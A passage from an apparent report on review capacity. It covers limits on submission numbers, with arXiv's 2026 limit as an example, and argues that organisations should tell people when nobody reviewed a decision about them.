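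A limit on the number of submissions is the more robust part of the scheme, though people can respond by making each submission longer. The preprint server arXiv introduced such a limit in 2026, allowing each person two submissions a month. Even with the full scheme, half of the demand in the tenth year exceeded capacity in the median simulation, so the institution would still have to turn submissions away, delay them or leave them unreviewed.

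### Saying that nobody reviewed a decision

An organisation can reasonably let some decisions take effect without review when errors do little harm and people can easily have them corrected. This saves reviewer time, but every error in those decisions takes effect at first. The organisation should tell the people affected that nobody checked the decision and how to challenge it.

Organisations have reasons to avoid admitting that they review only some decisions. "We review every decision" sounds safer than "we review 43%", although in the example the second organisation catches three times as many errors. Laws that treat fully automated decisions more strictly give them another reason. Regulators can counter these incentives by asking for the share of errors that reviewers catch and the time they spend on each review, as well as the share of decisions that a person approved.
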